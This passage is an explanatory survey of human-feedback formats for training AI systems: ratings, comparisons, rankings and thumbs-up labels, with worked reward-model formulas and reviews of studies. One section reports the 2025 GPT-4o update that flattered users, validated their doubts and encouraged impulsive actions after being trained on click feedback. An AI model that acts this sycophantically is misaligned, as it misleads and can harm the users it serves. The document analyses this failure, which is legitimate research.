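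In one test, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators two answers together and had them rate each from 1 to 7. These ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Annotators gave ratings in both cases, so the difference cannot come from choosing instead of scoring. But the researchers did not repeat the separate ratings, so part of the 58% may again be ordinary inconsistency.

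### Dense answers and accurate answers

The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* gives a more specific explanation, that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare answers. This would fit the psychology well, since density is easy to see in a single answer, but two of the paper's examples show the opposite.

In one example, the chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people under a long list of rules, and both answers broke some of them. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer, denser one, and one of those two explained that the simpler answer was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules, and gave the dense answer an average of 2 and the simpler one an average of 4.

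In the other example, the task was to explain what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, using a supplied text. One answer summarised the text and the other copied it until it ran out of space. All three people who compared the answers chose the copy because it had more detail. The raters gave the copy an average of 4 and the summary an average of 5, and one rater pointed out the copying.

In these examples, comparing drew attention to the differences between the answers and away from the instructions they were supposed to follow. Two examples are too few to show which effect is more common, but they are enough to show that comparing does not always lead people to the more accurate answer. Guidelines for comparisons should therefore remind annotators to check each answer against the task.

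### When the same people did both

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study by the chipmaker Nvidia. For each question, three to five annotators scored two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie but could reject both answers as invalid.

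Ratings and comparisons agreed far more closely than in the 2023 study. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. This is to be expected, because the annotators compared the answers just after rating them and may have wanted to be consistent. They also saw both answers while rating, so the study does not test the effect of joint evaluation.

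Data cleaning removed much of the remaining disagreement. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which the three still differed widely. Also dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero (22%) raised it to 0.878. This final figure measures agreement on the selected data, not on chatbot answers in general.

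Selecting the three most similar judgements also affects another finding. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions than ratings. But if annotators saw no difference and chose "slightly better" for either answer at random, three annotators would all pick the same side 25% of the time. With four annotators, the three most similar judgements would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five they would always agree. The 45.5% could therefore reflect real distinctions or just the selection, depending on how many people judged each pair.

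### Reward models trained on each format

Training reward models on the ratings and on the comparisons is a better test of what each kind of data contains. Wang and colleagues started every model from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A model succeeds on a question if it gives the better answer a higher score.

They tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

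loss with a margin = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

loss with a weight = −m × ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

The margin requires a larger gap in scores for a stronger preference. If annotators found an answer much better and the model scores it only 1 point higher, the model has ranked the answers correctly, but the loss is still 2.13 with a margin, compared with 0.94 with a weight. If the model instead scores that answer 3 points lower, the weighted loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00, so the weight concentrates training on serious mistakes.

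| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then preferences with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the training uses all the information in it. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted preferences supports this, because minor changes to the project moved the scores by as much. For example, removing 42 questions that might overlap with RewardBench lowered the best result from 93.7 to 93.3. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, which makes small differences even less meaningful. Cleaning the data mattered more than the format,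 since the best result fell to 92.3 without it.

Ratings did surprisingly well, given that RewardBench tests models on pairs. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that such a test might favour models trained on comparisons.

Training on ratings and then on preferences worked best, raising the score to 93.7. Adding the same ratings as pairs did not help, so the preferences seem to contain information that the ratings lack. A later adjustment raised the model's score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on RewardBench in October 2024.

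Preferences had a larger advantage when the researchers skipped the reward model and trained the chatbot directly on pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. On one test of how often a chatbot's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model, the chatbot trained on real preferences scored 40.4% and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6%.

Ratings also have a practical advantage, because a model trained on them produces scores that can be interpreted. On the HelpSteer2 scale, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. In contrast, the best preference model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

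Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains only preferences. More than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English, compared 40,476 pairs of answers. The best models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test, compared with 77.3% for the same starting model trained on the older preferences. The new dataset is larger and more varied, so the improvement is not evidence about the format. The researchers consider RewardBench no longer relevant, because the best models exceed 95% and some questions contain accidental clues to the right answer. The near tie of 2024 remains untested on the harder benchmarks because the new dataset doesn't include ratings of the same answers.

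### Whether people repeat their preferences

Reward models can only be as good as the judgements they learn from, and people do not always repeat their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

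| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Not all the changes were reversals, since a participant who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but 75 comparisons are too few to establish this. Even if all of them were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Participants were less consistent overall than the experts who judged paintings, who repeated their answers 78% to 93% of the time.

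Inconsistent judgements limit how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability p, independently each time. Two reports then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 73.9% when p is about 0.85, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 85% of the reported preferences. The study's own reward model matched 72.8%. The researchers tested it only on strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 821 usable judgements.

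*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also finds that qualified people struggle to give consistent preferences between complex, high-quality answers, and that their choices can be circular. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the inconsistency includes disagreement between people as well as changes of mind.

### Learning how strong a preference is

The usual pairwise loss treats slight and strong preferences the same. But the strength of preferences can show which of two answers is better even when nobody has compared them with each other. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C.

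In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses only the order of preferences by strength, not how much stronger one is than another. It sorts comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator decided. Because some annotators are faster than others, it can sort each annotator's comparisons separately. It then trains the reward model to score two answers further apart when the preference between them is stronger.

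For two comparisons, let s₁ be the predicted gap for the stronger preference and s₂ the gap for the weaker one, each calculated as the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The method adds an artificial third entry with a gap of 0 at the bottom of the list. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two items, to calculate the probability of the whole order:

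P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, P is 0.42. If the reward model swaps the two gaps, P falls to 0.17. The ordinary pairwise loss would be the same either way, because both winners are still right. The entry at 0 also trains the model on the direction of each preference, since a comparison with a negative gap would rank below it. With only one comparison in the list, the method is identical to Bradley-Terry.

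Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Agreement among the four worked best. It raised accuracy by 3 percentage points over ordinary training on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, and matched ordinary training's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because annotators spent part of the time explaining their choices.

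The weak result for stated strength seems to conflict with HelpSteer2, where using strength as a weight raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. Part of that gain may have come from agreement between annotators, because HelpSteer2 averaged strength over up to three of them, and the average was high only if they agreed.

How strongly annotators say they prefer an answer can also depend on which company employs them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company mostly gave clear preferences, while the average preferences from another company clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, although the second company's questions may have been easier. Sorting within each group, as ResponseRank does, avoids treating "much better" from one company as equal to "much better" from the other.

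Using agreement to measure the strength of a preference requires several people to judge every pair. If a budget allows 40,000 judgements, a developer can collect one for each of 40,000 pairs or four for each of 10,000. Needing 30% fewer pairs does not by itself offset collecting four times as many judgements per pair.

### What one comparison costs

Comparing long answers takes much longer than comparing videos or paintings. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, ten times as long as the experts in PPAINT spent on a pair of paintings. Agreement was still only moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.47).

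Most of this time probably goes into reading, so asking for more than one bit of information adds little time. When annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the task took 455 seconds, 9% longer. CH-Wang and colleagues did not time ratings, but an annotator who has read two answers closely enough to compare them could probably rate both in a few more seconds, as in HelpSteer2.

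To create training data, a language model rewrote, one at a time, the passages marked as disliked. Each version formed a training pair with the one before it, so one annotated pair of answers yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. When people compared the resulting chatbots, the one trained on the rewrites scored 1,634 Elo points and the one trained on ordinary preferences scored 1,465, which corresponds to the first winning 73% of the time. With only 263 comparisons among seven models, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points.

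For AI annotators, cost depends more on the number of judgements than on reading time. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each made with the answers shown in both orders, or about twice as much per comparison as per rating. Five answers to a question need five ratings but form ten pairs, so comparing every pair cost about four times as much as rating every answer.

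## Ranking several AI outputs at once

An annotator who ranks four chatbot answers compares six pairs at once. But because those six results come from a single judgement, they give less information than six separate comparisons. The best-known figure in favour of ranking is a sixteenfold reduction in votes, but other changes contributed more to that reduction than the larger sets did.

### How InstructGPT used rankings

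OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 on people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers asked for rankings to speed up the work, but they do not report how long a ranking took.

Four answers form 6 pairs, and nine form 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and trained the reward model on each one separately, it overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and predicting new judgements less well. In a set of nine, every answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data.

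The pairs are not independent evidence either, because one misplaced answer can reverse all eight pairs that include it. Once the pairs are shuffled, that single mistake looks like eight separate judgements.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step and averaged their losses:

loss for a ranking = −(sum of ln σ(r₁ − r₂) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

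As in the loss for a single pair, r₁ is the preferred answer's score and r₂ is the other's. If the reward model scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, matching the labeller's ranking, the losses for the three pairs are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, which average 0.25. The model now had to process each answer only once per ranking, and it predicted new judgements much better.

Averaging also stops large sets from dominating. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that prompts with more answers would otherwise count for more because they produce more pairs. A ranking of nine answers would have six times the weight of a ranking of four. Averaging gives them equal weight, which arguably undervalues the longer ranking, since it can hold 18.5 bits of information and the shorter one only 4.6.

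Rankings, like paired comparisons, don't determine the scale's zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model, which ResponseRank uses to order preferences by strength, offers another way to learn from a ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best item in the set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the score of the item ranked first, r₂ the score of the second, and so on down to r_K, then

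P(ranking) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + … + e^r_K) × e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + … + e^r_K) × … × e^r_(K−1) / (e^r_(K−1) + e^r_K)

Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The annotator picks A first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and then prefers B to C with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. The expected order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.49. The order B, A, C has a probability of 0.22, and the reverse order C, B, A has a probability of 0.02.

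With two items, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The two models also give the same probabilities for any pair within a larger set. A comes before B in three of the six possible orders, and the probabilities of those three add up to 0.73, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of 1.

This agreement follows from the assumption that the other items in the set do not affect the choice between A and B. People may not behave that way. If C gives a different date from A, the annotator may notice that A's date is wrong and move A below B.

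### What a ranking is worth

Because the two models give the same probabilities for pairs, a developer can split complete rankings into pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, as OpenAI did. But this treats the pairs as independent. In the example, this assumption gives a total probability of 13% to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that fitting whole rankings and splitting them into pairs both approach the right scores as rankings accumulate, if people follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward model is linear. With enough data, fitting whole rankings gives a smaller error. In their simulations, the difference was larger for sets of nine outputs than for sets of four.

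Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, also find that splitting works, even when sets vary in size. They describe its standard deviation as "just slightly larger" in their simulations, but the uncertainty of a score is much easier to calculate, by a factor of 720 for sets of eight.

Their formulas can also be used to work out how many separate comparisons a ranking is worth. The simplest case is a large collection of equally good items. The last three columns give the number of separate pairwise comparisons that would make the scores equally precise:

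| Items in the set | Pairs in the set | Whole ranking | Ranking split into pairs | Best item only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Splitting a ranking of four outputs into pairwise comparisons loses only about 6% of its value. Counting it as six separate comparisons is a much bigger mistake, because it is worth fewer than four. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs but is worth only about a third as many separate comparisons.

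Enlarging the set adds little information when only the best item is picked. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) is consistent with this. In its tests on a driving simulation and a lunar-landing game, ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. By the same formulas, the ranking is worth 2.3 comparisons and the pick 1.6.

Splitting an incomplete ranking into pairs can distort the scores. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that if researchers use every pair whose order is known and weight them all equally, the scores may stay wrong however much data they collect. In best-worst scaling, for example, choosing the best and worst of four items leaves the middle two uncompared, and those two are often close. Suppose one item should beat each of three equally good others 75% of the time.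 Among the pairs that best-worst choices reveal, it wins 76.5%, and collecting more answers would not remove the difference.

Researchers who need independent pairs can use each item only once, for example by taking A against B and C against D from a ranking of four. This yields two comparisons from a ranking worth 3.8 comparisons. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) relies on this method to test whether two groups have different preferences.

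Even those two pairs are independent only if the Plackett-Luce model is right. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the same property to show that rankings can speed up learning, but says that the gain "might be an artifact" of the model. If a set contained several copies of answers A and B, the model would count each comparison of A with B as an independent judgement, whereas an annotator would probably decide once and apply that decision to all the copies. Similarly, an annotator who favours long answers will favour them throughout the set. The values in the table are therefore best read as optimistic estimates.

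### K-Sort Arena

K-Sort Arena is a public website where users enter a prompt and see four images or videos from anonymous AI systems. They can rank all four or pick the best, and ties are allowed. In *K-Sort Arena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) contrast the site with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. According to the paper, Chatbot Arena matched models at random and scored them with Elo.

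Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating votes on 50 imaginary systems whose true order they had set in advance. They counted the votes each approach needed before its estimated order became correct and stayed correct. Elo with random pairs needed 11,692 votes, 16.3 times as many as the 716 that K-Sort Arena needed.

K-Sort Arena differs from the Elo system in three ways. It uses sets of four, it stores a mean and an uncertainty for every system, much as TrueSkill does, and it chooses opponents deliberately. Li and colleagues also ran their method with pairs, which shows how much the set size contributed:

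| Method | Votes | Outputs viewed | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, random pairs | 11,692 | 23,384 | 11,692 |
| K-Sort Arena with pairs | about 1,500 | about 3,000 | about 1,500 |
| K-Sort Arena with sets of four | 716 | 2,864 | 4,296 |

Moving from pairs to sets of four only halved the number of votes, whereas the other two changes together had already cut it by a factor of nearly eight. Users would still view about as many outputs, so sets of four save time only if ranking four outputs takes less than about twice as long as comparing two. With sets of six, the ranking improved faster at first but then fluctuated before settling, so Li and colleagues chose four.

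Of the other two changes, the choice of opponents clearly mattered. With sets of four and random opponents, the order was still fluctuating after 3,000 votes, more than four times as many as the full method needed. Matching systems only by similar strength also left the order unsettled, because each system met too few of the others. Strictly adaptive pairing of essays has the same weakness.

The statistical model's contribution is harder to isolate. In a test with pairs, Elo rankings had not settled after 3,000 votes, while K-Sort Arena's model settled after about 1,500, or about 2,000 when 5% of votes could contradict the true order. But Li and colleagues do not state whether both methods chose opponents in the same way.

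Elo is also a weak standard for this purpose. It adjusts the scores after every vote, so the order of similar systems can keep changing unless the adjustments shrink over time, as they did in PPAINT. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once would avoid this, but the simulations did not include one.

By August 2024, professors and graduate students had cast more than 1,000 votes on the real website, which covered 30 image generators and 11 video generators. Li and colleagues count each ranking of four outputs as six pairwise comparisons, for a total of over 6,000. Under the Plackett-Luce model, 1,000 rankings of equally good outputs would provide about as much information as 3,800 separate pairwise comparisons. Li and colleagues also count picking the best of four as three comparisons, but it provides about as much information as 1.5. Picking the best may still be a good use of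 a voter's effort, because it takes one click and ranking takes four.

### A formula that contradicts its description

To form a set, K-Sort Arena starts with the system that has taken part in the fewest comparisons. It then gives every possible opponent a value and picks the three with the highest values. Li and colleagues print this formula for the value of matching systems i and q:

U = |S_i − S_q| + α × √(ln n / n_iq)

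S is a cautious estimate of a system's quality, equal to its mean minus three times its uncertainty. n is the number of comparisons so far, n_iq is the number between these two systems, and α is usually 1. The second term favours pairs that have rarely been compared. According to the text, the first term favours systems of similar strength, but as printed it favours systems that differ in strength.

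Suppose that after 400 comparisons, a system with a score of 20 has met two possible opponents four times each. One scores 21 and the other 30. The second term is √(5.99 / 4), or 1.22, for both. Adding the score gaps of 1 and 10 gives 2.22 and 11.22, so the software would pick the much stronger opponent. Subtracting the gaps instead would give 0.22 and −8.78, and the software would pick the opponent with the closer score.

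The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, but only the simulation code could confirm it. If the simulations used the formula as printed, the speed came from matching unequal systems, and the explanation in the text is wrong. The paper's proof does not settle the question, because it is a general result about balancing choices that have worked well against untested ones and does not show that similar opponents are more informative.

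### Rankings from a vision-language model

AI systems can also do the ranking. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to help train a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna received four groups of images from the arm's attempts and ranked the images in each group by how close the task was to completion. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the arm then learned from the reward model.

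The researchers tried rankings of three, four and five images, fitted either whole with Plackett-Luce or split into pairs. They also tried two pairwise methods. One asked for a direct choice, and the other asked the model to analyse both images first. Each figure is the average success rate over five training runs:

| Format | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three images, whole ranking | 74% | 40% | 22% |
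| Four images, whole ranking | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Five images, whole ranking | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Three images, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Four images, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Five images, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Two images, direct choice | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Two images, analysis first | 92% | 39% | 28% |

Whole rankings had the highest averages for the door and the button, but no set size was best throughout. For the drawer, the best whole ranking averaged 86%, while the pairwise methods averaged 89% and 92%. The drawer averages therefore do not support Katkuri and colleagues' conclusion that in every task, at least one size of whole ranking performed as well as or better than the other methods.

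Taking the best result from three set sizes also favours rankings, because it gives them three chances at a high score. Averaged over all sizes and tasks, whole rankings succeeded 52% of the time and split rankings 54%, compared with 55% for direct choices and 53% for choices after analysis. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. With direct choices, for example, success at closing the door ranged from 0% to 100%.

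Whole and split rankings did not differ significantly either. The largest gap, 26% against 7% for the button with five images, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 after.

Surprisingly, rankings did no better overall, even though each one determined the order of three to ten pairs and every method judged the same number of groups. The model may have made more mistakes when ordering several similar images. Katkuri and colleagues do not report how often its rankings matched the arm's true progress, which would have tested this explanation.

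Collecting fewer judgements seemed to lower success rates. With one group of three images per round instead of four, success with the drawer fell from 74% to 49% for whole rankings and from 83% to 55% for split rankings, though the runs again varied widely.

### Choosing what to compare

The biggest improvement in the robot study came from selecting images from different stages of the task instead of at random. With one ranking of three images per round, this raised the success rate with the drawer from 27% to 93%.

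That comparison uses only three runs, in which random selection happened to do poorly. Two further runs with random images reached 85% and 80%, which raises the average over all five to 49%. The difference is still large, and it fits the neurologists' experience that varied sets of videos were less tiring to sort.

Good sets are hard to find when there are many items. A hundred items form about 3.9 million sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) look for the group of small sets that would be most informative about all the items under a Plackett-Luce model. They use D-optimality, a standard criterion for minimising the combined uncertainty of the model's estimates.

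A common way to solve such a problem is to start with a rough plan and improve it in steps. At each step, the software finds the set that would add the most information and shifts some of the budget towards it. Checking every set would take too long, so Thekumparampil and colleagues check only a random selection at each step.

This kind of planning differs from adaptive pairing if the software fixes the plan before any answers arrive. Early lucky results then cannot influence which items appear together later. In adaptive pairing, that influence inflated the reliability of essay scores. The disadvantage of a fixed plan is that the software cannot use early answers to choose later comparisons.

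The benefit of longer rankings may depend on which outputs are selected for ranking. In a 2025 paper cited by Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient if the sets are informative enough. They also found that splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in practice than fitting them whole.

### Images and long texts

Li and colleagues chose sets of four for images and videos because people take in both faster than text. They timed ten trained participants with sets of two, four and six images, and described the extra effort for four as acceptable. When the prompts were long, participants spent much of their time reading them, so the number of images had less effect on the total time.

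Long answers take far more time to compare. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two answers about a document. If nearly all of that was reading, four such answers would take about 14 minutes and nine about half an hour. By the end, the annotator might remember the first answer poorly or have to reread it.

However, the time it takes to read answers is also a reason to use sets, because a person who has read an answer can compare it with several others. Under the Plackett-Luce formulas, ranking four answers gives as much information as about 0.96 pairwise comparisons per answer read, while comparing two gives 0.5. Ranking would therefore yield almost twice as much information for the same amount of reading, if people ranked four answers as accurately as they compared two.

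Ranking four answers at once can keep its advantage even if annotators judge each pair somewhat less accurately. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two answers 75% of the time when comparing them alone. By the same formulas, the advantage would disappear if the annotator's accuracy on pairs within the set of four fell to about 69%.

InstructGPT provides a little evidence that people can rank text without a large loss of agreement. Its labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues compare with 73% among researchers in an earlier summarisation project. But the people and the texts differed between the projects, and agreement depends heavily on how similar the answers are.

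A developer could directly measure how much accuracy is lost by ranking larger sets. Annotators would rank some answers in sets of four and, some days later, judge some of the same pairs one pair at a time. They would judge other pairs this way on both occasions, to show how often people change their minds anyway. If choices changed much more often for the pairs from sets, the larger sets would be reducing accuracy, and the developer could use the recorded times to decide whether they were still worth using.

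## Yes-or-no labels in training AI systems

A ranking of four chatbot answers shows which one an annotator likes best, but all four may contain the same dangerous mistake. With binary labels, the annotator can reject all four. Users also often supply such labels unprompted by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Training on binary labels can work about as well as training on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. But a thumbs-up does not show what the user approved of, and after adding these clicks to ChatGPT's training, OpenAI released a version in 2025 that flattered its users.

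### The case for binary labels

A comparison requires someone to read two answers to the same question. A chatbot normally writes only one, so a developer who wants comparisons has to arrange for a second. A thumbs-up needs only the answer the user has already read. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes binary labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences, but gives no figures.

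Binary labels also record whether an answer is acceptable, which comparisons do not. If two chatbot answers both give the wrong dose of a medicine, a comparison still produces a winner, and the reward model learns to score it above the loser. HelpSteer2's annotators could reject both answers as invalid, which amounts to adding a binary label to the comparison. A model trained on binary labels can use σ(f), where f is an answer's score, to estimate the probability that people will accept that answer. A score of 0 then means an estimated 50% chance of acceptance, so a developer can use the scale to decide whether to show an answer.

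This advantage shrinks as a chatbot improves. If 95% of answers pass, a yes-or-no label carries only 0.29 bits of information on average, and it can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

### How KTO trains on single answers

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, trains a chatbot on answers marked desirable or undesirable, without a reward model. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

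KTO keeps an unchanged copy of the original model and measures how training has altered the probability of each answer:

r = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original)

z₀ = the average of r over answers that the trained model would write

value of a desirable answer = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

value of an undesirable answer = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

loss = λ_D or λ_U − value

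The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the original. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the software pairs each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question, averages r over these pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. The number β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from z₀.

Suppose r is 12, z₀ is 2, β is 0.1 and both λs are 1. If the answer is desirable, its value is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.27. If it is undesirable, the loss is 0.73, and training will make the answer less likely. If a crude change to the model raised r to 22 and z₀ to 12, the loss would stay the same because it depends only on the difference between them, so training has to find what distinguishes desirable answers.

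The weights λ_D, for desirable answers, and λ_U, for undesirable ones, correct for unequal numbers of the two labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15 when there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs, compares r for the preferred answer (r₁) with r for the rejected one (r₂):

loss for a pair = −ln σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

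KTO and DPO treat surprising labels differently. Suppose r for an answer labelled desirable is 50 below z₀, perhaps because a user clicked the wrong button. With β at 0.1, KTO pushes that answer's r upwards less than 3% as strongly as it would if r equalled z₀. DPO pushes at almost full strength when r for the preferred answer is 50 below r for the rejected one. KTO is therefore less likely to learn from mistaken labels, but it may also fail to learn from correct labels on difficult answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions.

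### KTO against training on pairs

In their main experiments, the researchers took collections of preferences and split each pair, marking the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. KTO and DPO could then learn from the same answers. These are the percentages of correct answers after training one small language model with each method:

| Test | Before either method | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer from each pair |
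|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| School mathematics | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Programming | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Hard reasoning | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO performed much better in mathematics and reasoning and about the same elsewhere. It kept most of this advantage with half the answers removed, so it did not depend on having both answers in a pair.

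The results were closer when GPT-4 judged open-ended answers. In one test with a different model, the KTO-trained chatbot beat a set of reference answers 65.2% of the time and the DPO-trained one 60.0%, but their 90% confidence intervals overlap. KTO matched or beat DPO across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also outperformed DPO on one model after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers.

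These experiments show that a developer can train on single answers without losing quality, but not that people label single answers as well as they compare them, because the labels came from preferences. If both answers in a pair were bad, the better one still counted as desirable. Real thumbs-up clicks would also differ because users choose which answers to label.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

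### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

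OpenAI therefore blames the clicks for only part of the problem. It doesn't report training the same model without them, so outsiders can't tell how large that part was.

Comparisons might not have prevented the sycophancy, because a user who enjoys agreement can reward it as easily by choosing the more agreeable of two answers as by giving a thumbs-up. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The company's measures in such tests include side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and usage. OpenAI does not give the result for each measure, so it is unclear whether the side-by-side comparisons favoured the sycophantic model.

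The problem seems to lie more in what users reward than in how many answers they see. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users liked it. A binary label for a narrower question, such as whether the answer endorses a mistake by the user, would have counted flattery against the model.

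### Dividing one question into sixty

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the general question of whether an image or video is good with a checklist of 61 questions for images and 64 for videos, such as whether the hands in an image are free of obvious errors. Annotators trained by a specialist company judged 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, using more than ten examples of each judgement as a common standard.

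Some of the yes-or-no answers were derived from ratings on a scale. Annotators rated the clarity of an image on five levels, from "very clear" to "completely blurry", and the researchers converted each rating into answers to four questions: whether the image is very clear, whether it is at least clear, whether it is not blurry, and whether it is not completely blurry. An image at the middle level gets a no to the first two questions and a yes to the last two.

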